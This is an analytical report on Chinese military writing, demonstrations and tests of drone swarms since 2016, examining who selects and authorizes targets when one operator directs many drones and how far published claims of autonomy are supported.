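# Chinese military writing on drone swarms and the human role in commanding them

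## Drone swarms, the Chinese military and the steps of an attack

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate and adjust to one another's actions while carrying out a shared task. Since about 2016, military universities, state-owned arms companies and officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party) have written about swarms, simulated them and flown them, often aiming to have one person direct the whole group. In January 2026, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, reported on a test by the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's main university for science and engineering, and claimed that a single person could control more than 200 drones. According to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), some of these drones scout, some jam or act as decoys, and others attack. The article does not explain who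 approves an attack, so it is unclear who chooses what the drones hit.

The one choosing might be the soldier, a commander who gave an order hours earlier, an engineer who set up the recognition software, or the software itself. In most designs it is some mixture of these. Making progress on the question requires splitting "choosing" into smaller acts and asking who or what performs each.

### What counts as a swarm

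Researchers have no agreed definition of a swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, proposed a working definition of a swarm as a system of several robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a common goal. Some of the experts it cites accept two machines as a swarm, while others require at least 40.

A swarm differs from a drone light show because its drones coordinate with one another. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, Intel flew 1,218 drones in what was then a record display, and an outside computer commanded every one of them. A drone that drops out of a show like that leaves a hole in the picture, but when one drops out of a swarm searching a valley, its neighbors detect the loss and divide its share of the ground among themselves.

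A swarm also differs from a group of separately piloted drones, which people coordinate over the radio or across a room. Operating drones this way takes many people. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite an estimate that keeping a single Predator, the American surveillance and strike drone, in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people. Much of the military appeal of a swarm is that a few people could operate many drones.

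These arrangements can look alike to an outside observer. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli concede that without knowing the algorithms, it is hard to tell a swarm from a large group of drones that ignore one another. They mention a Chinese company's 2017 show with 1,108 drones, which came with claims of "independent thought" because drones that fell out of step landed by themselves. But a drone can follow a safety rule to land when something goes wrong without any information about the other drones. Military footage of drones in a tidy formation is likewise weak evidence of a swarm.

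Once the drones coordinate, the human role has to change. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli regard direct control of each unit as counterproductive and most likely impossible. An operator who looked at each of 200 drones for three seconds would need ten minutes to view them all, and by then the first picture would be long out of date. The operator therefore has to direct the group, and software must make some decisions that a pilot used to make. The swarm's design determines which decisions those are, and its size alone does not force anyone to hand over the choice of target.

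### Intelligentized warfare and the texts about it

PLA authors discuss swarms as part of what they call intelligentized warfare, the stage of war shaped by artificial intelligence. They place it after mechanized warfare, which replaced muscle with engines and emphasized range and firepower, and informatized warfare, which from the 1990s connected the machines through networks and made information what the two sides fought over. Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, compares the Chinese government's defense white papers from 2015 and 2019. The first described war as evolving toward informatization, and the second added that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon."

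The term "intelligentized warfare" is loosely defined. Iida quotes a group at the PLA's National Defense University who define it as warfare "supported primarily by AI technologies and methods," which could cover nearly any use of modern computers in war. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, studied 52 articles from Chinese party, government and military outlets and found no consensus on a definition. They did find a common distinction: in informatized warfare, computers assist people, whereas in intelligentized warfare, AI takes over functions that people used to perform. Most of the writers also insist that humans stay in command. A general definition cannot settle whether AI can take over the choice of targets while humans remain in command of it.

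Chinese texts on the subject differ considerably in how useful they are as evidence of the PLA's views. Strategy books such as *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest research institute for military science, come closer than anything else in the open literature to an institutional view. But they are too general to say much about individual drones, and they are no substitute for the PLA's combat regulations, which outsiders cannot read. The academy's journal, *China Military Science*, carries longer arguments by named officers and scholars. An article there is good evidence that a serious person in the system holds a view and that editors thought it fit to print, but not that the PLA has adopted it.

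Much of what foreign analysts quote comes from *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, which accounts for 69 percent of the articles in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that such articles may not represent official policy and often treat technical problems only briefly. A colonel who writes that swarms will soon understand a commander's intent may be describing an actual program, expressing a hope or borrowing an idea from a film. The newspaper is most useful where its writers disagree, since disagreement suggests that there is no official answer yet.

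Engineering papers and patents have the opposite strengths. They have to specify the algorithm's inputs and outputs, so a reader can often see where a target list enters and whether a person supplied it. This makes them strong evidence about designs. They are poor evidence about what military units own, because a paper may report only a simulation of a dozen drones, and an inventor can patent a method without building the swarm.

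State television is the least useful source on this question, although it attracts the most attention abroad. Its footage can show that drones flew and roughly how many, but its commentary on autonomy is best treated as advertising until another source supports it. According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, a CCTV report likened the operator of a system from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned defense company, to a person flying 100 kites on a single string. The comparison makes control sound easy but leaves out what the operator decides. Claims are also harder to assess when they reach readers indirectly. Rediff, for example, took the 200-drone claim from a Hong Kong newspaper's account of a broadcast.

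Foreign analysts usually read several of these kinds of writing together. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), from CNA, the American research organization where Pollpeter and Kerrigan also published, covers Chinese writing from 2019 through 2024. It finds that China intends to speed up swarm development but has largely lagged behind the leading military powers in swarm research. An army that is behind has reasons to write confidently about the future, so its claims about what machines will decide may be overstated.

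### The steps of an attack

In an invented example, a commander sends 40 drones over a 10-by-20-kilometer stretch of hills where analysts believe an enemy unit has hidden six air-defense launchers (trucks that fire missiles at aircraft). The attack then proceeds in eight steps.

1. **Search.** The drones divide the 200 square kilometers among themselves, about five each, and look.
2. **Detect.** Their sensors pick out 30 objects that could be vehicles.
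3. **Classify.** Software gives each object a label. Nine receive the label "launcher." Five of the nine really are launchers, three are decoys, and one is a civilian crane truck with its boom folded. The sixth launcher, under a net, gets the label "truck."
4. **Select.** Someone or something decides which of the nine to attack.
5. **Assign.** Each selected target gets a drone, or two.
6. **Authorize.** A person gives permission to use force.
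7. **Strike.**
8. **Assess.** The remaining drones look at the result. A launcher that survived goes back to step 4.

People can act at every one of these points. A staff officer can set the boundary of the search, an operator can notice the crane and correct its label, and a commander can cross two launchers off the list because they are beside a school. Someone can call off a drone in its last seconds, or look at the smoke and decide not to send a second. Software can also do all of this except authorize the attack, which is by definition a person's act, though that person may have done it long beforehand.

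Selecting a target is easy to confuse with assigning drones to it, and this confusion can make a demonstration seem more impressive than it is. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe an arrangement in which a person selects the target and authorizes the swarm as a whole, and the drones then assign themselves to the attack based on distance and what each one carries. The drones may swap roles in flight, which looks sophisticated, without choosing what gets hit. Much of what CCTV reported about the NUDT test, in which drones divided up scouting, deception and attack, is consistent with this arrangement, but it is equally consistent with a swarm that picks its own targets.

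In a 2019 *PLA Daily* article that Iida summarizes, Yuan Yun and two co-authors list target selection and permission to attack as separate parts of tactical command. They see AI increasingly taking over both because it reacts faster than people do, but they would keep direct human command of some operations, such as politically sensitive ones.

One objection to dividing the attack into these steps is that they start too late. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that debates about autonomous weapons focus too much on selecting and attacking targets, when in practice many people at several levels of command have already narrowed the options. An analyst who nominates one target and passes over another shapes the commander's choice before the commander sees a list. In the invented case, an engineer also shapes that choice by setting the score above which the software labels something a "launcher".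 The crane driver's life may depend on this threshold, which nobody in the hills that day chose. Suppose it is 60 percent and the crane truck scores 70, so the software labels the truck a launcher. A threshold of 90 percent would have excluded the truck, but perhaps also two real launchers.

The objection is right, but the eight steps are still useful for identifying at which step those earlier decisions take effect.

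### Four degrees of authorization

"A human authorized the attack" can mean at least four things, and the crane truck fares differently under each.

The narrowest permission covers one strike. The swarm sends back nine pictures, and an officer approves or refuses a strike on the object in each. If the officer recognizes one of the objects as a crane, the officer refuses that strike.

With a target list, the officer approves particular objects before launch, such as the six launchers, each with a photograph and a last known position. The swarm may attack only those objects. The crane is safe unless the software mistakes it for one of the six, which could happen if a launcher has driven off and the crane has parked in its place. A person still chooses every target, but earlier and using older information.

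When the target is a class, the officer approves a description, in this case air-defense launchers of a certain type, wherever the swarm finds them in the hills. All nine labeled objects qualify. No person has seen the crane or knows it is there, but the software's label is enough for the swarm to attack it.

Under the widest permission, the officer allows attacks on any military vehicle inside a set area for the next hour. Most of the 30 objects may now be at risk, including some that drove into the area after the officer gave the order.

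Under strike-by-strike approval, authorization comes after selection. In the other three cases it comes before the search begins, and for a class or an area it comes before anyone knows what there is to select. People who agree on all the facts can therefore still disagree about who chose the crane. Some will say the commander did, because the order covered whatever the software would label a launcher. Others will say that a person cannot choose an object they don't know exists. The commander may well be responsible in either case. But if selection means deciding which object or person to attack, then under a class or area permission the software selects, and the person has decided only the limits within which it does so.

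An order can combine these degrees of permission, for example by allowing attacks on one class of target, inside one area, for 20 minutes, with a limit of six strikes. A narrower permission does not guarantee more thought. A staff that spends two days checking a list of six launchers has probably exercised more judgment than an officer who taps "approve" nine times in a minute.

### In, on and outside the loop

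Most writing on autonomous weapons, including Chinese writing, sorts systems by the person's place in a decision "loop." With a human in the loop, a person controls the drone or must approve the act beforehand. With a human on the loop, the drones act by themselves within their instructions while a person watches and can intervene. With a human outside the loop, the drones carry out the task based on how they interpret the commander's intent, and nobody intervenes.

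Labels such as "human in the loop" are useful, but they leave out most of what one would want to know, most obviously how much time the person has to decide. If nine strike requests arrive together and the launchers will move in 45 seconds, the officer has five seconds for each. By any definition, both this officer and one with an hour and a lawyer in the room are humans in the loop.

The officer approving the targets might notice the crane's boom in nine video clips, but not on a map where the software has marked the crane with one of nine identical red triangles. An officer using the map would be approving the software's label without seeing the object itself.

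It is even harder to classify cases where the officer doesn't respond. Suppose the screen gives the officer ten seconds to answer. In one version of the software, the drone doesn't strike without an answer, so the human is in the loop. In another, the drone goes ahead if there is no answer, so the human is on the loop. An officer who turns away to take a radio call would stop the attack in the first version and let it proceed in the second, without deciding anything. The difference could be a single setting that wouldn't show up in a demonstration film.

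A broken radio link prevents human supervision just as an officer's inattention does, and may do so for much longer. CETC claims that one person can control 96 of its drones. In a 2026 state-media video quoted in Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), its engineers add that even with "zero signal" the drones can still complete the mission together, and that they operate "entirely on their own without human controls." The engineers may mean that the drones keep formation, continue searching, or continue attacking. A person cannot intervene over a dead link, so a swarm that launches with a human on the loop can have the human out of the loop a few minutes later, without anyone ordering the change. Whether this happens depends on whether the designers programmed the drones to respond to a lost signal by turning back, circling and waiting, or carrying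 on under the last permission they received.

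## What Chinese analysts took from American swarm programs

Chinese articles on drone swarms often open with foreign swarms, usually American ones. *Some Thoughts on Drone Swarm Operations* (2019), by Luo, Wu and Wang of a PLA unit, makes a typical argument. It says that better radars and air defenses have made it harder for large, expensive drones to get through and survive. According to the paper, the leading military powers have responded with research and trials of swarms, hoping to gain an advantage in numbers and cost, and this has made swarms an important line of development. The paper concludes that the PLA urgently needs to study them too.

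One reason for this habit is that the Americans started first. *A Study of the Development of Mainland China's Drone "Swarm Operations"* (2021), by two Taiwanese officers, Chen and Xu, traces the concept to American proposals of the late 1990s, which it says deeply influenced Chinese research. Elsa Kania, who studies the PLA, wrote in *Swarms at War* (China Brief, 2017) that the PLA had "closely, consistently" tracked swarm research at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology. That research was part of the Third Offset, an American strategy for staying ahead of China and Russia through technologies such as autonomy.

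Some Chinese papers deal entirely with American or other foreign swarms. *Research on Operational Capability and Countermeasures of the U.S. UAV Swarm* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 Chinese article on American swarms and the Third Offset, and *Research Progress and Development Analysis of Foreign Army Drone Swarm Operation* (Gu, 2022) surveys several countries. Some Chinese research still responds to American plans. Asia Times (June 2026) described a paper by an NUDT team on attacking American carrier groups from 3,000 kilometers away. The team presented its plan as an answer to Distributed Maritime Operations, the US concept of scattering warships to make them harder to attack.

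These authors probably have two further reasons that they don't state. An officer who wants money for swarm research has a better case if a rival is ahead. It is also safer in an open journal to discuss a test that the Pentagon has publicized than one the PLA has kept secret.

These articles are tricky to use as evidence of what the PLA can do or intends, because a Chinese author's description of swarm capabilities may be a paraphrase of American publicity. A foreign analyst who quotes such a paraphrase as evidence about the PLA is mistaking an American claim for a Chinese one.

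### Perdix, Gremlins and mosaic warfare

Perdix was a drone small enough to hold in one hand, and fighters could release it from their flare dispensers. In October 2016, three US Navy jets released 103 of them over California, and the drones then flew in formation and adjusted to one another. The Pentagon announced the test the following January and compared the drones to a single organism with a shared brain. They carried no weapons, so the test did not show how a swarm would choose a target. No American unit is publicly known to have taken Perdix into combat service.

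DARPA began the Gremlins program in 2015 because small drones can't fly far and are expensive to throw away after each use. A transport aircraft was supposed to carry the drones toward the fight, release them in flight, and catch them in the air after their mission so they could be used again. The goal was to recover four drones within half an hour. In October 2021, after a string of failed attempts, a transport aircraft caught one. No American service is known to have adopted the system.

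Mosaic warfare, which DARPA officials began to promote in 2017, was an idea about how to build a whole force. They compared an advanced fighter or warship to a jigsaw piece, which fits in only one place and leaves a hole when it is lost. The tiles of a mosaic are cheap, and one can replace another. A commander might combine a radar on one drone, a jammer on a second and a missile on a truck, then recombine whatever survived an attack. DARPA funded software to connect systems that were not designed to work together. Some of this thinking passed into later American efforts to link the services' sensors and weapons, but the United States has not rebuilt its forces as a mosaic.

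The most visible Chinese response to the American tests was to fly more drones. Kania observed that Chinese demonstrations seemed to follow American ones deliberately, with larger numbers. CETC flew 119 drones in June 2017, five months after the Pentagon announced its flight of 103. But she warned that it was difficult to compare how sophisticated the two countries' efforts were. A higher count is little help in making that comparison, because it may reflect better coordination or just a bigger budget for drones.

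Mosaic warfare also appears in Chinese work as a way of arranging a network. In *Island air defense electronic countermeasure equipment system construction and effectiveness evaluation*, Cao, Ou and colleagues (2023) compare how well a centralized combat network and a mosaic one stay connected under attack. If ten jammers all take orders from one command post, an enemy can cut off all ten by destroying the post. If each jammer is instead linked to three others, the enemy has to destroy all three to isolate it.

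This kind of resilience is an advantage, but it does not ensure human control. The surviving jammers could still be connected to one another after losing contact with every officer authorized to give them orders.

### Who is ahead

Chinese authors disagree about how far their country is behind, partly because they compare different things. According to CNA, a 2021 article in NUDT's journal calls American progress in swarms a "realistic threat." Its authors may not be on the university's staff, since two of their names also appear on *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2020), which came from the Air Force Engineering University.

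Because the PLA treats American swarms as a threat, it has reason to learn how to stop them as well as to build its own. CNA noted in a September 2025 commentary that Chinese military researchers are closely following foreign work on defeating swarms with directed-energy weapons such as lasers and high-power microwaves.

Another 2021 article, in the journal *Ship Electronic Engineering*, draws a more useful comparison, which CNA reports as one between China's work on large formations and American work on combat missions. To keep a large formation together, drones have to know where their neighbors are, avoid collisions and adjust when one drops out. In a combat mission they may also have to search, tell a launcher from a crane truck, and deal with enemy jamming. If the comparison is right, the big Chinese flights up to that time mostly tested swarm functions that involve no decision about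 what to attack.

The Chinese analysts' description of the American programs is a little generous, at least for Perdix and Gremlins. The publicized Perdix flight largely tested formation and coordination, and the hardest part of Gremlins was catching the drone. Other DARPA projects did rehearse missions, such as having a swarm isolate a building in a city. Still, both countries' best-known demonstrations tested flying together more than choosing targets.

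In 2023, an article in the Chinese magazine *Weapon* judged that China was catching up. This fits a pattern CNA finds in Chinese writing of the past five years, in which authors acknowledge a late start and then claim that China is drawing level or even moving ahead. CNA is more cautious, saying that the gap "may now be closing" and that it is unclear how much autonomy the PLA's swarms have achieved.

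The articles from 2021 and 2023 do not establish that China closed the gap in two years, because different writers produced them without applying a common test. Such a test may not exist. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), reviewing how Chinese and foreign researchers evaluate swarms, complain of unclear indicators, vague standards and backward methods. Without an agreed measure, writers can report rapid progress if they count drones in the air, but very little if they assess what the drones can do by themselves.

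The preface to *Autonomous Control of Crewed and Uncrewed Aircraft Inspired by Bird Flocks*, a book in a Chinese robotics series whose foreword is dated November 2022, states that swarm autonomy has not yet had a key breakthrough and that swarms can therefore hardly decide the course of a war. It recommends combining the "high intelligence" of crewed aircraft with the "low intelligence" of the swarm, and expects this arrangement to remain useful for a considerable time.

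This pessimism is compatible with the claim in *Weapon*. China could have caught up with the United States in building and launching swarms while neither country had drones that could be trusted to handle a confusing battlefield without help. The book argues for keeping people involved because pilots are still better at some of the thinking, so its argument would no longer hold if drones became as good at it.

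### Eight drones against a destroyer

Chinese authors also cite American figures. CNA reports that a 2022 article in a Chinese ordnance journal cites a simulation from the US Naval Postgraduate School in which eight drones attack a destroyer and an average of 2.8 get past its defenses. The figure is attractive to anyone arguing that swarms can beat expensive warships because it is precise and comes from the US Navy itself.

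The simulation appears to come from *UAV Swarm Attack* (Balbuena, Casserly and colleagues, 2012), a project by eight master's students. They used Microsoft Excel to model a destroyer's sensors and weapons against small drones that arrive simultaneously and destroy themselves on impact. They ran the attack 500 times, allowing chance to vary the outcome. The average was 3.82 hits, which is worse for the ship than the 2.8 cited. It is unclear where the lower figure comes from. It could belong to another version of the work or be a copying error.

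The students built the model to compare ways of protecting destroyers, and it is best suited to that. Adding close-in guns, which fire rapidly at targets near the ship, reduced the average from 3.82 hits to 2.50, at an estimated cost of $816 million for 62 destroyers over 12 years. Adding better jamming reduced it to 1.56, and adding decoy launchers as well reduced it to 1.12, for a total of $2.86 billion. The students also found that better weapons helped more than better sensors. An author who quotes only the result for the unimproved ship omits the improvements the students thought the navy could make.

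The figure gives some support to the claim that, on the students' assumptions, several small drones arriving together could overload the defenses of a destroyer of that period. The 500 runs make the average more reliable as a description of the model, but they don't correct a wrong assumption, such as too low a hit rate for the guns, because every run uses the same assumptions.

One also cannot simply scale the result up to a larger attack. The Chinese analysts' figure is that the ship stops an average of 5.2 out of eight drones. If 40 drones attacked and the ship could stop only about five before it ran out of time, 35 would get through. If it stopped the same share as before, 65 percent, 14 would get through. The average for eight drones is consistent with both outcomes. Balbuena and colleagues also ran the model with five and ten drones, which provides more evidence than the single figure,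 but ten is still far from 40.

The simulation is also weak evidence about swarms in particular. The attackers arrive together, but drones can do that by following a timetable, without adjusting to one another. Some of the drones in the study are remote-controlled, and others are of the Israeli Harpy type, which homes in on radar signals. Measuring what coordination adds would require running the same eight drones with and without it. The students also chose the only target, the destroyer, when they set up the problem, so they did not test whether drones could pick the right ship out of a crowded harbor.

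Experience at sea suggests the opposite, though it isn't conclusive either. Warrior Maven, an American defense site, describes a US warship destroying 14 attacking drones launched by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. That was one engagement, with different drones and newer defenses than the students had modeled. *Defending Against Large Drone Swarms Is Focus of Playbook* (Hoag, 2020) describes new research at the Naval Postgraduate School on how to defend against swarms. It says that Intel's light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics had revived military interest in the problem. That display was not a swarm, so Chinese authors are not the only ones to draw military lessons from an imperfect example.

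### American rules on human judgment

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and the directive does not require a person to approve each strike. In some cases, permission to attack a class of targets in a limited area might be enough.

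A Chinese analyst could see this policy as a constraint that slows American swarms down, or as a weakness to exploit by cutting the link between the drones and the people supervising them. A more cynical analyst might call it a pretense, since it allows weapons that select targets by themselves.

The Chinese assessments that CNA describes compare numbers, missions and technical progress. In CNA's account, they don't discuss American rules on human control. Kania's article doesn't mention those rules either, although she discusses Chinese interest in both semi-autonomous and fully autonomous swarms. This is limited evidence of Chinese views, because CNA summarizes the Chinese articles and may have left out a passage on policy. But these sources give no good basis for saying that Chinese analysts see American human control as a handicap or as a pretense.

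If the original articles also omit this, it may be because engineers writing for *Ship Electronic Engineering* have little reason to review another country's weapons policy. They may also see autonomy as what makes a weapon advanced. In a note, China Brief quotes the PLA's official 2011 dictionary, which defines an intelligent weapon as one that uses artificial intelligence to pursue, detect and destroy enemy targets autonomously. The definition doesn't mention human approval.

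## Chinese swarm flights and tests since 2016

China's first publicized swarm flights were attempts to set records and involved no targets. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2016, CETC claimed a record for flying 67 fixed-wing drones together, ahead of the US Navy's 50. Mahon gives the number in *Swarm Intelligence Key to Future Development* but does not say how the drones took off or what they did in the air. A flight of 103 Perdix drones had already beaten CETC's record the month before, but the Pentagon had not yet announced it.

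In June 2017, CETC claimed through Xinhua, the state news agency, a new record for a drone swarm, with 119 aircraft. It launched them by catapult in several batches, and they then gathered into formations. Stephen Chen noted in *Chinese defence firm claims drone formation world record* that Xinhua gave neither a place nor a date for the flight.

Earlier that year the Chinese drone maker Ehang had flown 1,000 drones at once, far more than CETC's 119. But Ehang's drones had rotors and CETC's had fixed wings. A drone with rotors can hover if it gets too close to its neighbor, while a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay up, so the group must hold its spacing at speed. That is an engineering achievement, though drones can also keep their spacing by following routes that someone planned in advance.

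CETC then flew 200 drones, though sources disagree about when. Tate, in *China likely to deploy new multiple UAV launcher in near future*, dates the flight to November 2017. So does the South China Morning Post's *China tests swarm of 'suicide drones' launched from a truck and helicopters*, which names the CETC institute responsible. But Yicai Global, a business news service, presented the 200-drone record as new in May 2018, citing Xinhua. Most likely, there was one flight, which Xinhua publicized six months late, but there may have been two. Xinhua named scouting and emergency communication as uses and did not mention attack.

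These flights tested formation flying, so they don't show who chooses a target. In cooperative combat, each drone would also have to keep track of what the others have found, which jobs they have taken and what remains to be done. In the hypothetical search for six launchers, formation flying would cover only the stage before the search begins.

### Trucks, helicopters and a mock target

On October 13, 2020, CETC released the first Chinese footage of a simulated swarm attack. It showed a 48-tube drone launcher on a modified Dongfeng Mengshi, a six-wheeled armored vehicle, and at least two more drones leaving helicopters. The drones formed what Tate calls a small swarm and carried out the attack on a mock target. According to CNA, a report from a Nanjing aviation university described the trial as the "first practical test" of fixed-wing swarms for ground surveillance and precision strike.

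Tate reports that the drones sent pictures back to an operator, and the South China Morning Post adds that someone directed their movement from a tablet-like device. With live pictures and a way to steer, the operator could have chosen the target during the flight, but neither account says this happened. The testers would have known where the mock target was, so the operator could instead have entered its coordinates before takeoff and used the pictures only to see whether the drones hit it.

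Sources disagreed over how far along the system was. Four days after CETC released its footage, the Chinese magazine *Ordnance Technology* reported that the truck-mounted launcher would probably enter PLA service soon. A military insider told the South China Morning Post that such drones were "still in the early development stage," that jamming of their communications remained a worry, and that their artificial intelligence was too slow to react. The insider is anonymous, so the remark is hard to check, but unlike the magazine's forecast, it runs against the interests of anyone promoting the system.

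In May 2021, CCTV reported that CETC had tested a new launcher capable of releasing up to 200 fixed-wing drones, though the test itself may have released fewer. On the program, Senior Colonel Wang Mingliang, a professor at the Air Force Command College, called the test a very important step toward the PLA having a "true swarm."

Senior Colonel Wang's remark implies that the PLA did not have a true swarm in 2021, some three years after CETC had flown 200 drones. In CNA's account, he does not say what was missing. It was probably the algorithms that coordinate a swarm, which Wang Yingxun, a director at the Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics, considers far more complex than the "fixed script programs" that single drones use. If Senior Colonel Wang had the same distinction in mind, a formation's size alone did not make it a swarm by his standard.

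### The landing exercise of July 2021

On July 28, 2021, CCTV reported that an amphibious brigade of the 73rd Group Army, a large PLA ground formation, had used a swarm in an island-landing exercise for the first time. The brigade used an undisclosed number of small rotary-wing drones. CCTV called this the first time a swarm had led the attack in a large exercise of this kind. Frogmen who had reached the island earlier also scouted with handheld drones.

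According to CCTV, the drones were to "first detect the enemy's situation," after which the commanders would send troops to carry out the strikes. This is a fairly conventional division of work, with drones used for reconnaissance and people deciding how to respond.

A later article in the magazine *Weapon* said that in the same exercise, some drones scouted, some carried jamming equipment and "some launched suicide attacks." That would make the exercise the earliest known case of a Chinese combat unit using a swarm to strike. But CNA's summary of the CCTV broadcast mentions only the scouting. The article may include information that CCTV left out, or it may describe what such a swarm is supposed to do. It also doesn't explain how the attacking drones got their targets.

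It is also unclear how much the drones coordinated, since several soldiers could each have flown a quadcopter up the same beach. The exercise is better evidence that a combat brigade was practicing with groups of drones than that the drones in a group were acting together. The year before, NUDT authors writing about the use of drones in sea crossings and island landings had described Chinese swarm research as still "in the theoretical research stage."

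### The university test of January 2026

On January 20, 2026, CCTV broadcast the NUDT test behind the claim that one person can control more than 200 drones. Several vehicles launched the fixed-wing drones simultaneously. If each vehicle carried 48 drones, as CETC's 2020 truck did, the test would have needed five vehicles.

The new claims concerned the single operator and how the drones divided their work. More than eight years earlier, CETC had already claimed 200 drones, so the number was not much of an advance. According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster carrying a South China Morning Post report, CCTV said each drone could switch between reconnaissance, distraction and strike. Xiang Xiaojia, an NUDT researcher, said that the drones coordinate through "interconnection and autonomous negotiation." CCTV credited their abilities to extensive training in simulators and on real flights. Xiang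 also described a test under electromagnetic interference, in which the drones could plan their own routes and continue a search.

If these claims are accurate, the test went well beyond formation flying, because the drones negotiated over roles and divided up a search, which are some of the tasks of cooperative combat. But Xiang doesn't explain how an object becomes a target, and neither account of the broadcast mentions anyone approving a strike.

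The two accounts also differ over what the film showed. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, describes footage of a single operator directing 200 drones. NDTV describes more than one researcher monitoring the live status of multiple drones on a screen, and attributes the ratio to CCTV's commentary, which claimed that "even a single person can control" the swarm. Even if one person can control 200 drones, others may have helped during the test. DroneXL says the test showed coordination at a scale that American systems have not publicly matched. That may be true of the number of drones, but the reporting doesn't include the information needed to compare the coordination itself, such as how many targets the drones found or missed, or how often a person had to step in.

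### Atlas and the three look-alike targets

On March 25, 2026, CCTV's military channel showed CETC's Atlas system in the first episode of a series about uncrewed weapons. Atlas consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Each launcher carries 48 fixed-wing drones, and one command vehicle can reportedly handle 96, the load of two launchers. Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026) lists cameras, strike munitions and communications relays among the payloads. The crew can choose which drones to launch and in what order, for example scouts first, then jammers, then attackers.

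A launcher releases one drone every three seconds so that each has safe airspace around it. Emptying all 48 tubes therefore takes about two minutes and 20 seconds.

The film also included a test of target choice, in which technicians set up three similar-looking targets on a range, one representing an enemy command vehicle. According to am730's *CCTV Presents China's "Atlas" Drone Swarm*, the system carried out a coordinated reconnaissance, identified the command vehicle by itself and launched drones, which locked on and hit the target at the first attempt.

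Most English-language coverage stresses the words "by itself," but a Chinese report by Wu, *"Atlas" Drone Swarm Combat System Makes Its Debut*, states that the swarm's assigned task was to strike the command vehicle. People had therefore chosen the kind of target before the drones began looking, and the software had to work out which of three objects fit that description.

Whether this counts as the software selecting the target depends on what the technicians had given it, which the accounts of the broadcast don't make clear. If they had loaded pictures of that particular mock-up, they had chosen the target themselves and the software only had to find it. If they had given it a general description of a command vehicle, the software chose the object, and the arrangement was closer to permission to attack a class of targets.

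The news reports also don't settle whether a person approved the strike. None of them mentions anyone confirming the identification or permitting the strike, but this is weak evidence that nobody did, because a short report could easily leave out a technician pressing a button. The technicians had an obvious chance to approve the strike after the software identified the command vehicle and before the launcher opened. Or they may have given permission when they assigned the task, and then watched.

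If the launcher opened only after the reconnaissance, as reported, something else must have done the reconnaissance. Scout drones may already have been in the air, or the editors may have rearranged the footage. Either way, the film is a poor guide to exactly when a person could have intervened.

The test was also easy. A system choosing at random among three targets would hit the right one a third of the time. The coverage mentions only one strike, and CCTV could choose which attempt to show. It also mentions no trial in which the command vehicle was absent and the system should have attacked nothing. As the coverage describes it, CETC's range had no civilian vehicles, so the test could not show whether the system would make a mistake like the software's worst one in the invented hills scenario, where it labeled a crane truck a launcher.

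The accounts describe the large group of drones launching, holding a tight formation and avoiding collisions. The attack ended with a hit on one vehicle, and the accounts also do not say that 96 drones took part in it. None of the coverage establishes that 96 drones hunted for targets under one technician, though viewers could easily get that impression by combining the group flight with the strike.

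Comments from Chinese experts added to the impression that the drones were autonomous. Wang Yunfei, a military commentator, told the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, that the drones could independently recognize targets, allocate tasks and plan routes. In remarks carried by ZDNet Korea's *"One Person Flies 100 Drones"*, he argued that direct human control alone cannot handle these tasks. He may well be right, but the tasks he listed do not include authorizing the strike.

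Zhang Wei of CETC went further, describing large numbers of drones of different types that would be fully autonomous and, in a Chinese idiom, have the final say themselves. The Foreign Policy Research Institute quoted CETC's engineers saying similar things and took this as a claim about what the swarm can do now. But in Wu's Chinese text, Zhang's remarks read at least partly as a list of aims. One item is about developing ways to navigate without satellites. Zhang also included cooperation between drones and machines on land or at sea, which CETC still listed as a weakness six months later.

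### What CETC says a swarm has to do

That admission came in an article that CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute published in September 2026. Liang Rui (2026) summarizes it for the *Global Times* in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. CETC had spent a decade publicizing swarm flights, but in the article it warned that people are easily impressed by "hundreds of drones flying together" and that looking impressive is not the same as being effective in combat. The company proposed judging swarms by five capabilities and gave its view of Chinese progress in each.

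| Capability | What CETC says China has achieved | What CETC says is still lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of identical drones recover from losses, broken communications and interference | The same resilience in mixed swarms, across land, sea and air, under heavy disruption |
| Situational awareness | Several drones pool their data to screen targets, see through camouflage and fix positions | Reliable detection of small targets against a cluttered background |
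| Planning and decision-making | Large fixed-wing swarms change formation, plan routes and share out tasks | New tactics and adaptation against an opponent who is also adapting |
| Mission execution | Swarms deploy quickly and cover everything from reconnaissance to damage assessment | Coordination with ground and sea systems and with other services |
| Learning and evolution | Swarms improve through trial and error and through contests with opponents | Learning fully by themselves during operations |

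The achievements are a manufacturer's claims about its own field, and Liang Rui's summary includes no test results from CETC to support them. The gaps are more believable because CETC had little reason to invent them. It did have some reason to mention them, since a company like CETC would expect to be paid for the remedies it proposed, including more testing and more research on coordination and jamming resistance.

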